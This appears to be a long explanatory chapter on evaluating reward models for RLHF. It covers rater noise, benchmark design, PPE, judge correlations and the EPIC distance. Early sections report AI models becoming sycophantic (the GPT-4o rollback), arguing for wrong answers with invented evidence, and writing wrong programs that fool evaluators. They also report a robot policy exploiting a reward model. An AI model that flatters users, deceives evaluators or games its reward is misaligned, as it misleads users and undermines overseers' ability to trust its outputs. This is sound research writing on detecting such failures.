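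OpenAI changed several things at once, so the case doesn't show how much the thumbs ratings contributed. But it shows that a model can pass tests based on user approval and still prove unacceptable to its own developer within days. User feedback still had some use, since it was among the signals OpenAI was monitoring when the problem became clear in the two days after the rollout. But OpenAI could also judge the model against its Model Spec, a written standard that explicitly discourages sycophancy.

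### Wen and colleagues on misled evaluators

To measure how far approval departs from quality, researchers need tasks with known answers. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, used two such tasks. In one, a language model read a question about a long story, chose between two answers and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote programs to solve algorithmic problems. They trained 7-billion-parameter models with PPO. People then judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which was which.

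For the story questions, the team tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of similar arguments and the other on general chat preferences. For the programs, the team saw that evaluators mostly ran a few simple tests, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem. This reward correlated with human judgments almost as well as two humans' judgments correlated with each other (0.59 versus 0.63).

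Thirty-five experienced readers judged the story answers and had three minutes for each. Ten students experienced in Python judged the programs; they had ten minutes for each and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgments.

| Task and reward | Change in approval (points) | Wrong judgments, before → after | Wrong outputs approved, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, judgments of arguments | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
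| Stories, general chat preferences | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The outputs were hardly more correct after training. The trained models argued more consistently for wrong answers and invented more convincing evidence. Their wrong programs were harder to read but often passed every test an evaluator wrote. Evaluators spent slightly longer on these programs and wrote slightly more tests, so they had not become careless.

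Many readers took this as evidence that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead people. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, later examined the code and found two serious problems with the story task. The training code cut each story off so early that the policy could not have worked out the right answer for about 86–88% of the examples, and the reward models did not see the story at all. Training under these conditions can teach a policy to sound right even though it cannot learn which answers are correct.

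They repeated the training with the general reward model, but gave both it and the policy the full story and used a newer language model that reasoned before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed at about 50% in the original set-up. When they kept the newer model but removed the story again, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. The original team replied that limited information is part of a realistic human evaluation, but their paper had not mentioned these limits.

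Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human evaluation, retrain with the other reward model or rerun the programming experiment, where the code also cut off about a third of the problem descriptions. The error rates in the table still describe how those evaluators judged those outputs, but they are weak evidence about how often a properly built training run misleads people. They are better evidence about how reliable human approval is as a test. Approval of the story answers rose by 6.0 and 9.4 points, so a developer relying on approval would have accepted two reward models that lacked the information needed to identify the right answers.

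### Robots that open the wrong drawer

A test that measures the outcome exactly can also miss a reward model's blind spot if it counts only successes. *CRITICHACK* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this with Robometer, a reward model that uses eight camera frames of a robot's attempt to estimate the probability that it followed the instruction. In the main task, a simulated robot had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. Robometer did not receive the drawers' positions, but the simulator recorded them, so the researchers could count how often the robot failed by opening the upper drawer instead.

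The starting policy opened the middle drawer in 17.2% of attempts and made this wrong-drawer error in 14.1%. Over five training runs on Robometer's scores, successes rose by 10.2 percentage points and wrong-drawer failures by 10.9. Training on the simulator's completion signal raised successes by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.6, a change within the margin of error. A second visual reward model produced results similar to Robometer's. On a physical robot arm, wrong-drawer failures rose from 8.3% of trials to 24.2% after training on Robometer, compared with 10.0% after training on the completion signal.

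A developer who tracked only the success rate would have approved Robometer, and so would one who tested its accuracy. Robometer scored a random success by the starting policy above a random failure about 85% of the time. When the failure involved the wrong drawer, it did so only 54% of the time, barely better than chance. The overall accuracy was high because most failures in this test were attempts that achieved very little, which Robometer scored low.

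The condition that Shapira and colleagues derived for sycophancy explains why successes and wrong-drawer failures both became more common. Under the starting policy, successes scored 0.64 on average and wrong-drawer failures 0.61, while the average over all attempts was 0.32. Training moved the policy towards these two outcomes and away from the many low-scoring failures.

Luo and colleagues turned this into a check that developers can run before training. Developers run the starting policy, label the outcomes, score every attempt, and see whether the wrong-object failures score above the attempts those failures could replace. The check was correct in all nine of the researchers' studies, including seven where they made the prediction before training. It needs 120 to 512 labelled attempts, while one training run uses 5,040. Where no simulator can supply the labels, a person can label the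 attempts by watching the videos.

They also found a repair. After each simulated attempt, they moved the objects that the instruction had not named back to their original positions, re-rendered the images and gave those to Robometer. The robot then got no reward for opening the wrong drawer, and training no longer made that failure more common. But both the check and the repair depend on somebody having thought of wrong-object failures.

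### What different judges can and cannot catch

New raters correct only the errors they don't share with the old ones. In the example with 100 comparisons, a new panel reverses the verdict only if it picks the better answer in more than ten of the 20 disputed pairs. The evaluators in Wen and colleagues' experiment had not produced the reward models' training data, yet 71% to 90% of them, depending on the set-up, made more errors on the trained model's outputs. Shared instructions can also give separate raters the same bias. Casper and colleagues note that asking annotators to pick text that meets certain constraints can lead them to prefer evasive answers.

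Shapira and colleagues conjecture that labelling produces less sycophancy when the labeller did not write the prompt. People who label responses to their own prompts may reward a response for repeating their misconception, which a separate labeller is less likely to share. The researchers have not tested this conjecture, and a labeller who knows that the user is wrong may still favour the response that seems kinder.

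More time helps when raters already have the evidence they need. In the story task, the correct answers came from three to five people working without a time limit. But more time does not supply missing information. Casper and colleagues describe a robot hand that researchers trained to grasp an object, using human judgments of two-dimensional images. The hand learned to move between the camera and the object, which looked like grasping. A second camera angle could have revealed the distance between the hand and the object, but studying the same image for an hour would not have. Raters who have both time and information can still miss errors, as in the study of machine-written summaries.

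Experts can notice things that don't show up in user metrics, as the GPT-4o testers did. Those testers also knew the Model Spec well, so they were judging the model against an explicit standard as well as their own taste. Technical experience alone helped less in Wen and colleagues' study, where the Python programmers approved nearly half of the trained model's wrong programs. The programmers had only ten minutes each, so the result doesn't show what experts could do with a full day. Even with more time, a panel drawn from one profession would miss errors that the whole profession makes.

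Raters can detect some errors only after they see the consequences. In its first statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed the model's sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback. Liang, Hu and colleagues (*RLHS*, 2025) tested the effect of delay with 200 people and a shopping chatbot. Participants had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and had to ask the chatbot whether each product met it. They rated the chatbot after deciding what to buy, and again after buyers had learned whether their product met the requirement.

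The researchers had trained one version of the chatbot on immediate judgments and another on judgments made after seeing a simulated outcome of the purchase. A language model stood in for the human judges in both cases, and training used the comparisons directly, without a separate reward model. The two versions received almost the same immediate ratings, 3.74 and 3.69 out of 5. After buyers learned the outcome, the first version's rating fell to 2.65, while the second's was 3.71. Buyers regretted their choice in 64% of cases with the first version and 23% with the second.

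Delayed ratings still miss harms that people never discover. In Liang and colleagues' experiment, participants who bought nothing received no further information, so a chatbot that talked someone out of a good purchase would have kept its rating. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) found a similar gap in real users' feedback on conversations with a language model. The share of positive ratings was well below normal when a conversation had actually distorted a user's values or actions, but above normal when it had actually distorted their view of reality. The ratings covered whole conversations, and the study could not determine how users would have rated a different response. Still, the pattern makes sense, because people can regret their actions but have no reason to complain about a false belief they still hold.

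An exact verifier breaks the correlation most completely. When Wen and colleagues trained on actual correctness, the models' answers improved and their wrong answers misled people far less often. But a verifier's signal can still be incomplete. In Luo and colleagues' simulator, the completion signal rewarded opening the middle drawer and did not penalize also opening another. Training on this signal raised the rate at which the robot opened the upper drawer, across successful and failed attempts, by 5.0 percentage points (95% interval 0.6 to 9.6).

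## Agreement with human judgments kept out of training

Developers can test a reward model by setting aside some human comparisons before training it, then counting how often the finished model agrees with them. Most benchmarks for reward models work this way. This check is quicker than training a policy to discover that the reward model is bad, but the result depends on which comparisons the developers set aside and how reliable those judgments are.

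### Building and scoring the test

Each test item contains a prompt, two responses and a person's preference between them. Testers count an item as correct if the reward model scores the preferred response higher, and they usually drop items where the person declared a tie. If 700 of 1,000 items are correct, ranking accuracy is 70%, with a sampling error of about three points either way. The order of the responses may affect the judgment of a generative reward model that reads both together, so testers shuffle it.

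A reward model has not trained on a held-out comparison, but it may have trained on both of the answers being compared. Suppose the company with the homework tutor asks people to rank nine answers to each student question, which gives 36 pairs per question. If it uses 30 of the pairs for training and keeps six for the test, every answer in the test will also have appeared in training. A reward model that has learned that answer A beats B and B beats C can place A above C without recognising anything that makes an answer good. Testing on new pairs from old prompts can therefore show that the model failed to fit its training data, but little else.

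If the company keeps whole questions out instead, the test can also expose a reward model that memorised the old questions or cannot handle new topics. *Nemotron-Cascade* found that policy training often became unstable or collapsed when the prompts were unlike those in the reward model's dataset. It therefore trained the policy only on prompts from that dataset, which avoids the problem but leaves the reward model no better at handling unfamiliar prompts.

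Testing on responses from new language models exposes a different shortcut. If most of the preferred answers in the training data came from one model and most of the rejected ones from another, a reward model can score well by recognising the better model's style. It will still score well on new questions answered by the same two models, but may fail on answers from a third. Training also changes a policy's style, which in effect makes it a new model, so testing on new models is closer to how the reward model will be used.

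Testing with new raters exposes quirks of the old ones, such as a prolific labeller's preference for numbered lists, but not errors that both groups share. Changing the prompts, generators and raters together makes a test more demanding, but a low score then doesn't show which change caused it.

### What label noise does to the score

Even a perfect reward model will disagree with some labels, because people make mistakes. Let *a* be the share of items on which the reward model picks the better response, and *e* the share on which the person picked the worse one. Assume that the person's mistakes are random and unrelated to the reward model's. The two agree when both are right, which happens with probability a(1 − e), or when both are wrong, with probability (1 − a)e. So

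measured accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e = e + a(1 − 2e)

If a quarter of the labels are wrong, a perfect reward model scores 75% and one that is right 90% of the time scores 70%, so the real difference of ten points shrinks to five. With 40% of the labels wrong, it would shrink to two. Halving a difference at least quadruples the number of comparisons needed to detect it, so a benchmark with noisy labels can easily rank good reward models in the wrong order.

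A tester who knows *e* can reverse the formula and estimate the true accuracy as (measured accuracy − e) / (1 − 2e). But this fails if the labellers' mistakes aren't random, because a reward model that has learned them can score above the 75% a perfect one would get.

The correction also fails if the mistakes are concentrated on difficult items, which seems likely. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) emphasise in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* that complex or ambiguous prompts produce more disagreement. Suppose half the items are easy, with 5% of labels wrong, and half are hard, with 45% wrong. The average is still 25%, and a perfect reward model still scores 75%. A reward model that gets every easy item right but only 80% of the hard ones has a true accuracy of 90%. Measured against the labels, it scores 95% on the easy items and 53% on the hard ones, or 74%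 overall. From that score, the formula would estimate its true accuracy at 98%. The test has almost no power to detect errors on hard items, where a good reward model is most likely to make them.

### How often raters agree

Testers can estimate the error rate from how often two people agree on the same item. If each errs independently at rate *e*, they agree with probability (1 − e)² + e². At an error rate of 25%, they agree only 62.5% of the time.

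Human agreement varies widely with the question. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), pairs of annotators agreed in 88.9% of 90 cases on whether a response violated a particular rule. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), people agreed 56.0% of the time on which of two arguments was more persuasive, barely above the 50% expected by chance. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people said which of two responses they would rather receive, then answered again three days later. They picked the same response in 68.0% of 75 comparisons.

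The table shows these figures converted into error rates with the formula above. The last column is the accuracy a perfect reward model would reach against one person's labels.

| Judgment | Agreement | Implied error rate | Perfect reward model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a response violates a given rule | 88.9% | 6% | 94% |
| Preferred response, same person asked twice | 68.0% | 20% | 80% |
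| The same, if first rated "much better" | 73.9% | 15% | 85% |
| The same, if first rated "slightly better" | 58.6% | 29% | 71% |
| More persuasive argument | 56.0% | 33% | 67% |

The conversion is rough because the formula ignores the "about the same" option, which the people who answered twice could also choose, and because ten people are a small sample. Since the weaker preferences were so unstable, the researchers tested their models only on comparisons rated "much better", which gives cleaner labels but excludes the close comparisons.

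Percentage agreement can also mislead when one answer is much more common than the other, because people will then often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this using the formula (p − c) / (1 − c), where *p* is the observed agreement and *c* is the agreement expected by chance. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), two language models used as judges matched the majority of three experts at similar rates, 75.3% and 73.9%. But their kappas were 0.44 and 0.27, which imply that chance alone would have produced about 56% and 64% agreement.

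A reward model's score can exceed the agreement between raters. In *STATe-of-Thoughts*, a language model matched the human majority 72.0% of the time, while pairs of people agreed 56.0% of the time. A majority is less noisy than an individual, so this gap doesn't show that the model judged persuasiveness better than people do. If each person independently errs 25% of the time, a perfect judge matches one person 75% of the time and the majority of five people about 90% of the time. For a fairer comparison, the researchers removed one person and checked whether that person or the model agreed more with the rest. The model did at least as well as the removed person in 84.1% of these comparisons.

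### Noise and real differences of preference

When two people disagree, one may have made a mistake, or they may want different things. Asking each person the same question twice helps to distinguish these explanations. If people shared the same preferences and differed only through random mistakes, they would agree with one another about as often as with themselves. Agreeing with one another less often than that suggests that their preferences differ. This comparison is imperfect because people may remember their first answer or change their minds.

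Suppose that 60% of the tutor's students want a full solution, 40% want a hint, and each would give the same answer again tomorrow. None of the labels is a mistake. But if the reward model isn't told which student is asking, it can agree with at most 60% of them. The noise formula would count the other 40% as errors. Collecting more labels wouldn't raise the limit, but giving the model information about the student might.

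*Personalized RewardBench* is designed to test this case. Its developers generated one response that met a particular user's criteria and one that avoided them, while trying to keep both good in general. Depending on the subject, human annotators rated the preferred responses between 4.84 and 4.93 out of 5 on the user's criteria and the rejected ones between 1.44 and 1.49. No reward model exceeded 75.94% accuracy in any subject.

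In the main test, the reward models received no information about the user. The developers think the models succeeded because the users' criteria partly overlap with what most people like. The responses also differed in general quality. In the society and culture section, the preferred ones averaged 4.97 for helpfulness and the rejected ones 4.30, so a reward model could get some pairs right by favoring the more helpful response.

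Automatic estimates of label noise cannot separate mistakes from unusual preferences. Pan and colleagues used software that flags labels as probably wrong when a model's predictions contradict them. It flagged 1.44% of labels in PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, and 3.58% in HelpSteer, which contains ratings of helpfulness. The figures were much higher for HH-RLHF, a widely used set of judgments about helpfulness and harmlessness (38.97%), and SHP, which is based on votes by Reddit users (47.77%). Besides mistakes, the SHP figure probably includes minority tastes and votes that nobody could predict from the text. If it were the true error rate, a perfect reward model would agree with only 52% of the labels.

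### Preference Proxy Evaluations

Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) ran the most direct test of whether agreement predicts a policy's quality. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, they built a benchmark called Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), trained policies with some of the reward models it covers, and let the public judge those policies.

One part of the benchmark contains 16,038 votes by 6,120 people on Chatbot Arena, a public site where a user enters a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous language models and votes for one. The answers came from 20 models, and the prompts were in more than 121 languages. Frick and colleagues scored each reward model on its agreement with individual votes and on whether it ranked the 20 language models in the same order as the voters did.

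The other part replaces votes with answers that a program can check. It has 2,555 prompts from benchmarks of general knowledge, science, mathematics, coding and following precise instructions, each with 32 responses from a single language model. Frick and colleagues discarded most prompts on which fewer than 10% or more than 90% of the responses were correct. They then measured how often a reward model scored a correct response above an incorrect one, and how the quality of its top choice changed as the number of responses rose from 1 to 32. On the coding prompts, many reward models started to make worse choices as the number rose.

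The end-to-end experiment used nine reward models, each to train a separate copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The Llama model first generated 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts. For each prompt, the response that a reward model scored highest became the preferred response, and one at a randomly chosen rank became the rejected response. The random ranks were the same for all nine reward models. Each copy was then trained on its own pairs with an offline version of DPO, in which the policy generates no new responses during training. The nine resulting policies ran on Chatbot Arena for six days in September 2024, alongside three unmodified models, and received 12,190 votes.

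The best policy had a rating of 1216, the worst 1172, and the original model 1178. Four of the nine reward models produced a policy that rated slightly below the original model, though by less than the margin of error. Larger reward models did not always do better. The one with 340 billion parameters produced the lowest-rated policy, and one with 7 billion clearly beat another from the same family with 20 billion.

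Ranking accuracy on the human votes predicted these ratings best, with a correlation of 0.77. The correlation rose to 0.80 when Frick and colleagues gave more weight to the categories of prompt where a reward model did worst, perhaps because a policy can exploit any kind of prompt that the reward model scores badly. Among the tasks with checkable answers, mathematics was the best predictor. A reward model's ability to rank the 20 language models had almost no correlation with the ratings. A reward model can rank them correctly as long as its errors on individual pairs average out, but each of those errors affects training. Scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with the ratings.

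Nine reward models are too few to measure these relationships precisely. The standard 95% confidence interval around a correlation of 0.77 runs from about 0.2 to 0.95, and it doesn't account for accuracy being the best of many metrics. The benchmark votes and the final ratings also came from users of the same site, so a shared taste for a certain style would raise the correlation. When Frick and colleagues adjusted the ratings for style, the metrics based on votes became slightly less predictive, while those based on correctness did not. They warn that the results may not extend to PPO, in which the policy keeps generating new responses and has more chances to find the reward model's errors.

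Accuracy on the PPE votes has improved little since 2024, when the best dedicated reward model agreed with 66.6% of them. In 2026, Lai and colleagues tested much newer language models as judges and measured 64.7% for GPT-5 with reasoning, 69.8% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 60.4% for a small Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters. The same three models scored between 85% and 93% on a version of RewardBench 2, where the correct choice depends less on taste. Label noise and differing tastes would produce this pattern, in which judges of very different ability all score between 60% and 70% on the PPE votes.

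### Later evidence on predicting results

Other researchers have usually found a weaker link between agreement with human judgments and policy performance than Frick and colleagues did. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) reports only a weak positive correlation between accuracy and policy performance, and finds that reward models with similar accuracy can produce different policies. The PPO results for RewardBench 2 and the tests of harm-aware accuracy fit this pattern.

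Part of the problem is how people build the tests. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, compared 16 test designs on 14 reward models. They worked mainly on mathematics, where correctness, not raters' opinions, settles which answer is better. They measured overoptimization as how far each reward model's score drifted from actual correctness as the model chose among up to 1,024 solutions per problem. This takes over 500,000 scores per reward model, so they looked for a small test that predicts the result. The table shows the share of variation in overoptimization (r²) that six of the designs explained for two policies.

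| Preferred solutions | Rejected solutions | r², MetaMATH-Mistral-7B | r², Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| One written by a person | One from GPT-4 before RLHF | 0.032 | 0.010 |
| One rewritten by GPT-4o | One from Qwen1.5-7B | 0.683 | 0.453 |
| One rewritten by GPT-4o | One from a random model | 0.820 | 0.601 |
| One rewritten by GPT-4o | Three restylings of one GPT-4o solution | 0.214 | 0.068 |
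| One rewritten by GPT-4o | Three from random models | 0.915 | 0.740 |
| Three from random models | Three from random models | 0.943 | 0.841 |

For mathematics, the original RewardBench used the design in the top row, and it predicted almost nothing. The preferred solutions were written by humans and averaged 219 tokens, while the rejected ones were machine-written and averaged 407, so a reward model could pass by preferring short answers. Tests worked better when the preferred and rejected solutions looked alike and came from many generators.

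More comparisons per prompt also helped. In the bottom row, an item counts as correct only if all three right solutions score above all three wrong ones. A reward model that scores at random would get one item in 20 correct by this standard, compared with one in two for a single pair. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* likewise found that, on a fixed budget, adding responses to each prompt is more effective than adding prompts.

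The design that best predicted overoptimization did not best predict PPO results. One design had an r² close to 0.9 for overoptimization but only 0.74 for PPO, while another exceeded 0.83 for PPO. Kim and colleagues see this as a case of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less useful once people optimize for it. A benchmark tuned to predict one outcome may work only for the policy and algorithm that produced it. They extended their design to coding and safety, using best-of-16 sampling and nine reward models. In both areas, the design ranked the models better than existing benchmarks did, though the linear relationship in safety was not significant.

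A test can also check whether a reward model made the right choice for the right reason. On HelpSteer3, a set of human preferences, Lai and colleagues' measure of matching reasons had a correlation of 0.947 with the trained policies' performance, against 0.366 for accuracy. This contrast probably overstates the advantage of checking reasons, because all the reward models had accuracies between about 73% and 76%, and a correlation is usually low when one quantity hardly varies. Lai and colleagues had also trained two of their most successful reward models to give matching reasons. When they trained another on labels alone, the share of comparisons it got right for a matching reason fell from 44.5% to 40.1%, but the resulting policy's average score rose from 59.1 to 59.4 points. The reference explanations could also be wrong. Gemini 3 Pro wrote them, usually after being told which response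 people had preferred, so a wrong label would have led it to justify the wrong choice.

Accuracy is still useful for rejecting bad reward models. *Nemotron-Cascade* reports that low RewardBench scores usually meant poor policies. Its reward models had 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters, and their scores rose with size from 92.0% to 95.2%. The largest produced the best style-adjusted results on ArenaHard, a benchmark of difficult user requests. It also trained policies stably without special measures, while the smallest needed several to extend stable training from 350 steps to 950. A three-point gap on a nearly saturated benchmark, which here is a 40% reduction in errors, can therefore accompany a large difference in robustness.

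### Agreement across prompts and within one

Testers often check a judge's numerical ratings by calculating a single correlation with reference ratings over the whole dataset. A high correlation can hide that the judge cannot choose between responses to the same question. Suppose the answers to an easy question are all good and the answers to an obscure one are all bad. If a judge gives 0.9 to every answer to the easy question and 0.3 to every answer to the obscure one, its ratings will correlate well with the reference ratings, but it cannot pick the best answer to either question.

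Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, measured this effect with 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena and four responses to each. GPT-5's ratings of the responses had an overall correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores. After Landesberg subtracted each prompt's average from both sets of scores, the correlation was 0.27. Most of the variation in both sets was between prompts, which doesn't help in choosing among responses to the same prompt.

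Landesberg also calculated how much of the possible gain the judge captured:

recovery = (quality of the judge's choices − quality of random choices) / (quality of the best choices − quality of random choices)

For example, if four responses are worth 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68, a random choice is worth about 0.74 on average. Recovery is 100% for a judge that always finds the best response and zero for one that rates all four equally. GPT-5's recovery was 21.0%, and it found the best response 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing.

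Ranking accuracy avoids part of this problem because it compares responses to the same prompt, but easy pairs can still inflate it. Among pairs of similar quality that GPT-5 rated differently, it chose correctly 67.6% of the time. When Landesberg added deliberately bad responses, this figure rose to 88.2% and the overall correlation rose to 0.82, although GPT-5 was no better at the difficult choices.

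The format of the ratings caused some of the loss. GPT-5 used only about 20 different values and gave equal ratings to 66.5% of the similar pairs. In a separate test on 7,000 pairs, asking GPT-5 to compare the two responses directly reduced ties from 59.8% to 3.9% and raised recovery from 21.1% to 61.2%. But direct comparison did worse than separate ratings in a stricter test with four responses and limited computation.

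Landesberg also compared five judges on a smaller sample. Overall correlation again exceeded within-prompt correlation for all five, and their recovery ranged from 18.6% to 69.4%. The experiments tested only the choice among existing responses and didn't train any policies. The reference scores came with the dataset and may contain errors.

### When several judgments are defensible

All of these measures assume that each item has one correct label. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025) argues that many items don't, because the question is ambiguous or people disagree for good reasons. Testers usually collect several ratings, combine them into a single "gold" label for each item, and choose the automated judge that matches those labels most often. In the paper's experiments, judges chosen this way performed up to 34% worse than judges chosen by other methods.

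A tester can keep the whole distribution of ratings instead of only the majority label. Suppose six out of ten people call a reply rude. If the target is the majority label, a judge that gives "rude" a probability of 1 has no error. If the target is 0.6, that judge has a squared error of (1 − 0.6)², or 0.16, and a judge that gives 0.6 has none. The same method works for a Bradley–Terry reward model, because the difference between two responses' scores implies a probability that people will prefer the first. A tester can compare this probability with the share of people who did.

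A distribution of forced choices can still hide people who would accept either answer. Suppose four of the ten raters think the reply is clearly acceptable, two think it is clearly rude, and four think both views are defensible. If the last four all answer "rude", the majority label is "rude" by six to four. If the instructions tell them to answer "acceptable" when in doubt, the label becomes "acceptable" by eight to two, even though no rater's opinion has changed.

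Testers can avoid this by asking people to mark every answer they could defend. In the example, eight people would mark "acceptable" and six would mark "rude". A tester who accepts any answer that at least half the raters defend would then not penalise a judge for choosing either. The tester still has to choose that threshold, but the choice is explicit. RewardBench 2 applies a similar idea to questions with several right answers, but those answers are all factually correct, so nobody has to set a threshold.

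It also helps to report accuracy separately for items people agree on and items they don't. *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026) had five people label each response, and all five agreed on only about a quarter of the responses. On those, a language model giving yes-or-no verdicts matched the human label 93% of the time, and its performance fell as human agreement fell. Averaging over all the items would have mixed the model's errors on clear cases with disagreements that no judge could resolve.

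Even when it knows the distribution, the tutoring company still has to decide what the policy should do. If 60% of students want a full solution and 40% want a hint, the company could follow the majority, ask each student, or give everyone hints because its product is meant to teach. Each option serves a different true reward, and the company has to choose one before it can say which held-out judgments count as correct.

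## Measuring the distance to a known reward function

When designers can write the intended reward as a program, researchers can use it to generate preference labels, train a reward model on those labels, and measure how closely the model matches the original reward. Label noise and differences in taste can't affect the result, and the comparison doesn't require training a policy. But researchers need a suitable measure, because two reward functions can assign different values to every input and still rank all policies in the same order.

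### Different numbers, same ordering

Multiplying every reward by the same positive number multiplies every policy's average reward by that number, so the policies' ranking stays the same. The scale of a learned reward is therefore arbitrary. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) warns that this makes score margins incomparable across models. A reward model that scores preferred responses four points above rejected ones on average is not necessarily more confident than one that scores them half a point above.

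In tasks with several steps, potential shaping also preserves the ordering. Suppose a robot earns a reward each time it moves from a state s to a state s′, and each step of delay multiplies the value of a reward by a discount factor γ. Potential shaping assigns a number Φ to every state and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for the move. Let γ be 0.9, and let Φ be 5 at the start of a maze, 10 in a corridor and 0 at the exit. Entering the corridor from the start adds 0.9 × 10 − 5 = 4. Moving from the corridor to the exit adds 0.9 × 0 − 10 = −10, which one step of delay discounts to −9, so shaping changes the route's total by −5. Going straight from the start to the exit also adds −5. Every route from the start to the exit loses the potential of the starting state, so shaping cannot change how the routes rank.

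If the whole response counts as a single action, answering a prompt is a one-step task. Potential shaping then only adds a constant to all the scores for a prompt, and Bradley–Terry training leaves that constant undetermined.

These changes are harmless only for some uses. *Poolwise* points out that when a developer keeps the highest-scoring responses from a pool of many prompts, adding a constant to one prompt's scores can change which responses are kept. On the HelpSteer2 dataset, differences between prompts accounted for an estimated 34% to 64% of the variance in six models' scores, but essentially none of the variance in the human ratings. Scaling also matters when developers train with a KL penalty, because doubling the scores has the same effect as halving the penalty.

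### What unlimited data leaves open

Collecting more data does not remove every ambiguity. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, treat each kind of data as a function of the true reward. If two reward functions would produce exactly the same data, no learning algorithm can tell them apart from that data alone. They prove what remains undetermined even with infinitely many examples:

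| Data | What remains undetermined |
|---|---|
| Noisy comparisons of any stretches of behaviour | Rewards for impossible moves |
| Noisy comparisons of complete runs | Potential shaping with the same Φ at every starting state, and rewards for unreachable moves |
| Noiseless comparisons of any stretches of behaviour | At least the scale and rewards for impossible moves; in some environments, any change that keeps the order of the rewards and leaves zeros at zero |
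| Demonstrations by an expert who makes random errors | Potential shaping, redistribution among an action's outcomes, and rewards for unreachable moves |
| Demonstrations by a perfect expert | Anything that keeps the same actions optimal in the states the expert visits |

Noisy comparisons give more information about rewards than noiseless ones if the noise follows the Bradley–Terry model. When people pick one response 73% of the time, the model implies a difference of 1 between the rewards. When they pick it every time because there is no noise, the difference could have any size. The size matters when actions have uncertain outcomes. Suppose three outcomes are worth 0, 1 and 2, and a learned reward gives them 0, 1 and 10. The order is right, but a 30% chance of the best outcome and a 70% chance of the worst is worth 0.6 on average, which is less than getting the middle outcome for certain.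 Under the learned reward, the same gamble is worth 3, which is more than the middle outcome.

Redistribution means changing the rewards for an action's possible outcomes without changing their average. If an action leads to two outcomes equally often, rewards of 1 and 1 are equivalent to rewards of 2 and 0. But if the environment changes so that the second outcome always occurs, the action is worth 1 under the first reward function and 0 under the second. Skalse and colleagues prove that if data can't distinguish between reward functions that differ by redistribution, they put essentially no constraint on the learned reward in a new environment for actions whose outcome probabilities have changed.

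These results assume that people produce data in exactly the way the learning algorithm expects. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) found that very mild violations of this assumption in the demonstrations can cause very large errors in the inferred reward.

### EPIC, step by step

Subtracting one reward function from another gives a misleading measure of distance. Rewards of 0, 1 and 2 come out far from 0, 100 and 200, even though the ordering is the same, and rewards of 0, 0.01 and 0.02 come out very close to 0.02, 0.01 and 0, even though the ordering is reversed. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) proposed a distance that ignores scaling and potential shaping, called Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC).

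EPIC first converts each reward function R to a canonical form, which is the same for all functions that differ only by potential shaping:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

The expectation E averages over states S and S′ and actions A drawn from fixed distributions. The formula subtracts the average reward for leaving s, adds the discounted average reward for leaving s′, and subtracts a constant. If shaping raises the reward for every move out of s by 5, the average reward for leaving s also rises by 5, so subtracting that average cancels the change. For one-step tasks, the canonical form in effect subtracts each prompt's average score, as Landesberg did when comparing GPT-5's ratings with the reference scores.

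The next step is to choose a coverage distribution, which determines how often each move counts in the comparison. EPIC calculates the Pearson correlation ρ between the two canonical rewards over this distribution and converts it to a distance:

D = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

The distance is 0 when the correlation is 1, about 0.71 when it is 0, and 1 when it is −1.

For example, suppose the company with the homework tutor assigns a true reward of 0 to a wrong answer, 1 to a full solution and 2 to a hint. The table compares four learned rewards with these values, weighting the three responses equally.

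| Learned scores (wrong, full, hint) | Correlation | Distance | Response selected | True reward lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 12, 14 | 1 | 0 | Hint | 0 |
| 0, 2, 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Full solution | 1 |
| 1, 0, 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Hint | 0 |
| 0, 1, 100 | 0.87 | 0.25 | Hint | 0 |

A distance of 0 guarantees the right choice, but two learned rewards at the same nonzero distance can select different responses. If the true rewards of three responses are 0, 1, 2, then the learned scores 1, 0, 2 and 0, 2, 1 are equally far from them. Best-of-n sampling still selects the best response with the first set of scores, because the error only swaps the two responses it would discard, but it selects the second-best response with the second set.

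### Coverage and the regret bound

The distance also depends on the coverage distribution. If only one response in 100 is a hint and the rest are split evenly between wrong answers and full solutions, the scores 0, 2, 1 are at a distance of 0.15 instead of 0.5, even though the full solution still scores highest.

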